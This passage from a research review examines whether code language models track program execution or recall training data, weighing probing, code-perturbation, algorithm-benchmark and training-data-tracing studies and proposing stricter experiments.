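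The result for shuffled labels shows that the probes were not just fitting noise, but they could have used easier clues than the program's meaning. Silva and colleagues label every step, including those before the first edit, when the program still has the fault the agent is meant to repair. Half of the runs contain at most two edits, so a probe could improve its score a lot by detecting whether the agent has changed anything yet. The agent also runs tests and reads the results, which then become part of the text from which the model computes the hidden state. Scoring only the steps between an edit and the next test run would remove both clues.

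Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the program would be correct up to 50 steps later. With Laguna, the AUC fell from about 0.77 at the current step to 0.55 for 25 steps ahead on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. It then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60, respectively. They conclude that agents anticipate programs they have not yet written.

A probe could get a similar result by recognising easy tasks, because an easy task is likely to end well however many steps remain. A task may be easy because the language model's training data included the fix. Testing the probe on tasks it wasn't trained on prevents it from relying on memorised tasks, but the language model may still have memorised them. Silva and colleagues ran each task up to ten times, so they could compare successful and failed runs of the same task while holding the model's familiarity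 with it constant.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the Karel one. They generated 24,300 short Python programs with random variable and function names, and ran each one to find its answer. The model read the program followed by a comment such as "The value of result is", and the probe read the hidden state just before the answer.

Probe accuracy averaged 80.1% but varied widely between kinds of program. Probes averaged 94.2% on programs that pass a value through functions or containers unchanged, where the text already contains the answer. They averaged 63.3% when the functions also computed something. Some digits were also more common than others, which makes guessing easier.

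Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model could use the hidden state. They moved it into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this first produced the right answer an average of 10.7 layers after a probe could first read it, a gap of over a third of the network. As in the smaller models discussed earlier, information can be present before the model can use it.

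A model is very unlikely to recall a newly generated program as a whole, but it could still recall parts of it. One of Chen and colleagues' examples repeats `a, b = b, a + 1` four times, starting from 3 and 4. A model may have seen this line applied to small numbers in other code, along with the results. The guarantee against retrieval is therefore much weaker than in the Karel experiment. Chen and colleagues' probes also predict only the final answer, not the state after each line.

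Jiang and colleagues used labels more like Karel's program states. They had a model write solutions to HumanEval, a public set of Python exercises, and ran the code to record the final value of each numerical variable. They then trained linear probes to predict this value from the hidden state at the variable's last appearance. They compared three versions of the model: the original, one trained further with rewards for passing tests, and one rewarded for both passing tests and working out variable values. Probes on the third version had the lowest error at every layer.

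All three versions began with the same training on text and code, so comparing them measures the effect of the extra rewards, not how much the original model had learned about execution. The probe's training and test cases came from the same exercises, so the probe could have learned each exercise's typical values. Jiang and colleagues report no result for shuffled labels or an untrained network. It is also unclear whether the model had been given the program's input when they recorded its hidden states. If it hadn't, those states could not reflect the particular run.

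Yin and colleagues replaced the variable names in HumanEval exercises with random strings, and also compared solutions to the same exercise in five languages. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens and measured how similar the averages were. Similarity was high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A linear probe recovered the code's syntax least accurately in these same layers. Yin and colleagues conclude that these layers represent what the code does, independently of its wording.

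But two solutions to the same exercise also share a topic. A model could give two programs similar hidden states because both concern prime numbers, without representing what either one does. Yin and colleagues report that these layers are useful for finding code with the same function, so the states probably separate different exercises. A harder test would compare programs that differ only in a single operator, such as `<` instead of `<=`. Recall could also contribute to the similarity, because HumanEval and its solutions are public.

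### Changing the form of familiar code

Researchers can also reword a program without changing what it does, or change what it does while keeping most of the wording. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (Ahmed, Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of this kind of work. In such a test, a researcher might hide the operator in `if a < b`, ask the model to fill it in, and then swap the two branches, which makes `>=` the right operator. A model that relied only on which tokens often occur together would tend to give the same answer both times.

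Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the models had learned what code computes, beyond its superficial form. Their results are good evidence against reliance on crude word statistics but weaker evidence against recall. Programmers write conditions both ways round, so a model may have seen both versions many times.

*PLSemanticsBench* (2025) changed the rules of the programming language, much as Jin and Rinard did with their alternative semantics. Unlike in their study, the language model received the new rules in its prompt and had to predict what programs would do. Models that did well under the standard rules did worse under the altered ones.

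The drop suggests that the models rely on the usual meanings of instructions, but they could have learned those meanings as general rules. A model that could apply the usual rule for `+` correctly in any program might still make mistakes when `+` is redefined as subtraction. So the drop doesn't show whether the models remember programs or have learned general rules.

Changing a program can lower a model's accuracy even when the rules and the result stay the same. Chen and colleagues cite Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), who tried several such changes and found the largest drop when they unrolled loops, writing out the repeated steps one after another. The code's unfamiliarity could explain this drop, since programmers rarely write the same line four times in a row.

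To see where the difference arises, Chen and colleagues compared pairs of programs that carry out the same steps, one with a loop and one unrolled. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B formed a usable answer and kept it to the end in 35.5% of the programs with loops and 28.0% of the unrolled ones (leaving out the 1.6% in which no probe could read the answer). But probes could first read the correct answer at about the same depth in both forms. The main findings held when the researchers required probes to be correct at two or three layers in a row, which makes it less likely that the probes were right by luck.

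The loop and unrolled versions diverged later, as the model turned the answer into a form it could use. For programs that update two variables together, Chen and colleagues copied part of the output of two late layers from the loop version into the unrolled version. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying from a randomly chosen program corrected none.

In these pairs, the hidden states usually contained the right answer in both the familiar and the unusual form, but the model more often failed to output it when the form was unusual. A drop in accuracy after a change of form therefore does not necessarily mean that the model remembers only the familiar version.

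### Familiar algorithms in unfamiliar formats

Maveli and colleagues tested how reliably 15 models could reproduce 77 algorithms that the researchers assume every model has seen. Their benchmark has 599 problems in seven programming languages. The models whose size is known have between 7 and 34 billion parameters.

The paper reports an average pass rate of 41.2% for all 15 models, but its table shows that this is the average for the 13 with open weights. Including the two closed models raises it to 45.5%. Individual pass rates ranged from 12.9% to 88.0% and had little to do with model size. CodeLlama-34B was among the worst and gpt-oss-20B was the best. Much stronger models now exist, so the average matters less here than how the results vary with the form of the problem.

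Some of the algorithms work on graphs, which are sets of points with connections between them. A program can receive a graph as a list of connections (an edge list) or as a table with a row and a column for each point (an adjacency matrix). Maveli and colleagues report that pass rates for the same model and algorithm fell by more than 10 percentage points when the input changed from a list to a table.

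The algorithm doesn't change, so a model that had fully grasped it should only need to adjust how it reads the input. A model that depended on stored implementations would do worse with whichever format is rarer among them. The drop is therefore a sign that the models depend on familiar form, but it doesn't prove recall, because the table may be harder to work with. The table marks missing connections with infinity in some problems and zero in others, and it records each two-way connection twice, so the model has more opportunities to make a mistake.

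The drop was also measured on few problems. The 24 graph problems in seven languages account for 168 entries with an edge list, which leaves only 60 entries for all the other formats combined. Nobody knows how often each format appears with each algorithm in these models' training data. The evidence for recall would be stronger if the pass rate rose with a format's frequency after controlling for its difficulty.

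One could also ask a model to write a program that converts the table into a list and, separately, to write the algorithm for a list. If it did both but failed when given the table directly, the failure would be in combining the two steps.

Adding a published implementation of the algorithm to the prompt made little difference in Maveli and colleagues' tests. The average pass rate was 40.9%, slightly lower than without it, though on the 219 hardest problems it rose from 12.9% to 16.9%. If the models failed mainly because they had not memorised the algorithm, a copy of it should have helped much more. However, the copies came from an automatic search and were cut to at most 80 lines, so some may have been of little use.

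Maveli and colleagues argue that the models do not reproduce stored text. They compared 2,625 pairs of programs that different models had written for the same problem and found no identical pair. But this test does not compare the programs with the models' training data. Famous algorithms have many published versions, so two models could each copy a different one.

A smaller experiment in the paper gives better evidence against recall. Maveli and colleagues gave the models descriptions of six more algorithms and varied the name attached to each. With a correct description, gpt-oss-20B wrote a correct program in 85% to 92% of attempts, even when the name was wrong, invented or missing. When they kept the right name but changed one decision rule in the description, its success rate fell to 13%. A model that looked up the algorithm by name should have done well whenever the name was right and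 badly otherwise.

Nearly all of that 13% comes from one algorithm, for which the model still gave the correct result 75% of the time. It may have applied a memorised version of the algorithm instead of the altered rule. For the other algorithms, a wrong result is consistent with following the altered description, but Maveli and colleagues would have to check the output against that description to confirm this.

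The paper calls the six algorithms novel, but they include standard procedures, such as finding the longest path in a tree, that gpt-oss-20B has very probably seen. The experiment therefore shows that the model can work from a description, but doesn't show that it can do so for an algorithm absent from its training data. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a similar pattern but succeeded in only 12% to 22% of attempts when given a correct description.

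### Tracing answers to the training data

When the training data is available, researchers can search it for the source of an answer. Maveli and colleagues cite Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), who found near-verbatim copies of 3.6% to 20.8% of benchmark solutions in common training corpora. Researchers call this overlap between test and training data contamination, and it makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. The study also found that models did significantly better on problems for which they had seen similar solutions. But problems with many published solutions may also be easier, so the difference isn't a clean measure of recall.

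*OLMoTrace* (2025) finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, for models whose data is public. A match shows that the passage was available to copy. The absence of a match doesn't establish that the model generalised, because the training data may contain an equivalent program written differently, which a text search can miss.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each document in a sample of the training data had influenced a model's answer, whether or not its wording matched the answer. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems, using two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens.

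For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents mostly differed from question to question. For mathematical problems, the most influential documents often demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or a piece of code, but usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. The same document tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval and more like applying a general procedure.

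*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Wang, Antoniades, Elazar and colleagues used the Pythia models, which were trained on a public corpus, and measured how closely the models' output probabilities followed the frequency of related phrases in that corpus. The link was strongest for factual questions, and it grew stronger with model size only for those questions. In translation and mathematical reasoning, larger models produced more novel output.

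The contrast is partly due to the questions themselves. A model must have seen a person's date of birth to know it, but it can calculate the answer to an equation. An intermediate program state can also be calculated, from the input and the meaning of the instructions. These results make it plausible that models handle program states by applying a procedure, but neither study tested this.

Influence estimates are approximations, and Ruis and colleagues covered only a small part of the training data, so the answer to a problem could be in a document outside their sample. The estimate alone also doesn't show whether the model learned a rule from an influential document or is reusing a fragment of it.

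Nobody seems to have combined tracing with probes for program states. One could take a model with a public training corpus, generate short programs, and search the corpus for text that gives the same intermediate values for the same steps. If probes did equally well on states with and without such text, that would be evidence against retrieval. The search would miss some equivalent text, so this evidence would still be weaker than the evidence from Karel.

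### Scale, language and control flow

Probes can also read facts about a program from models with about 100 times as many parameters as the Karel model. This finding extends from a robot language with five instructions to real programming languages, although the evidence on intermediate values is mostly from Python. Yin and colleagues cover five languages, but they only measure similarity.

Chen and colleagues' programs include the conditionals and loops that Jin and Rinard removed from Karel, as well as function calls. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B formed a usable answer and kept it to the end in 59.2% of the programs with conditionals and 35.5% of those with loops. For function calls, the figure fell from 61.1% with one level of calls to 2.5% with three. The model had to answer without writing out any steps, so these figures don't measure what models can do when they reason in text.

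The evidence from unseen depths has not been extended in the same way, because it is not known which outcomes the models in these studies never saw. A closer counterpart would be to train a model from scratch on generated Python programs whose loops all run at least six times. The training text would show the input and the final result, as in Karel. Probes could then test whether the model represents the variables correctly after one to five passes through a loop.

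A cheaper version could train an existing model further on programs in an invented language. The model's earlier training data would contain no programs in that language, and the researchers would again control which outcomes it saw. They would still have to choose instructions that don't simply rename familiar ones. Otherwise, the model could translate a program into Python and recall the result.
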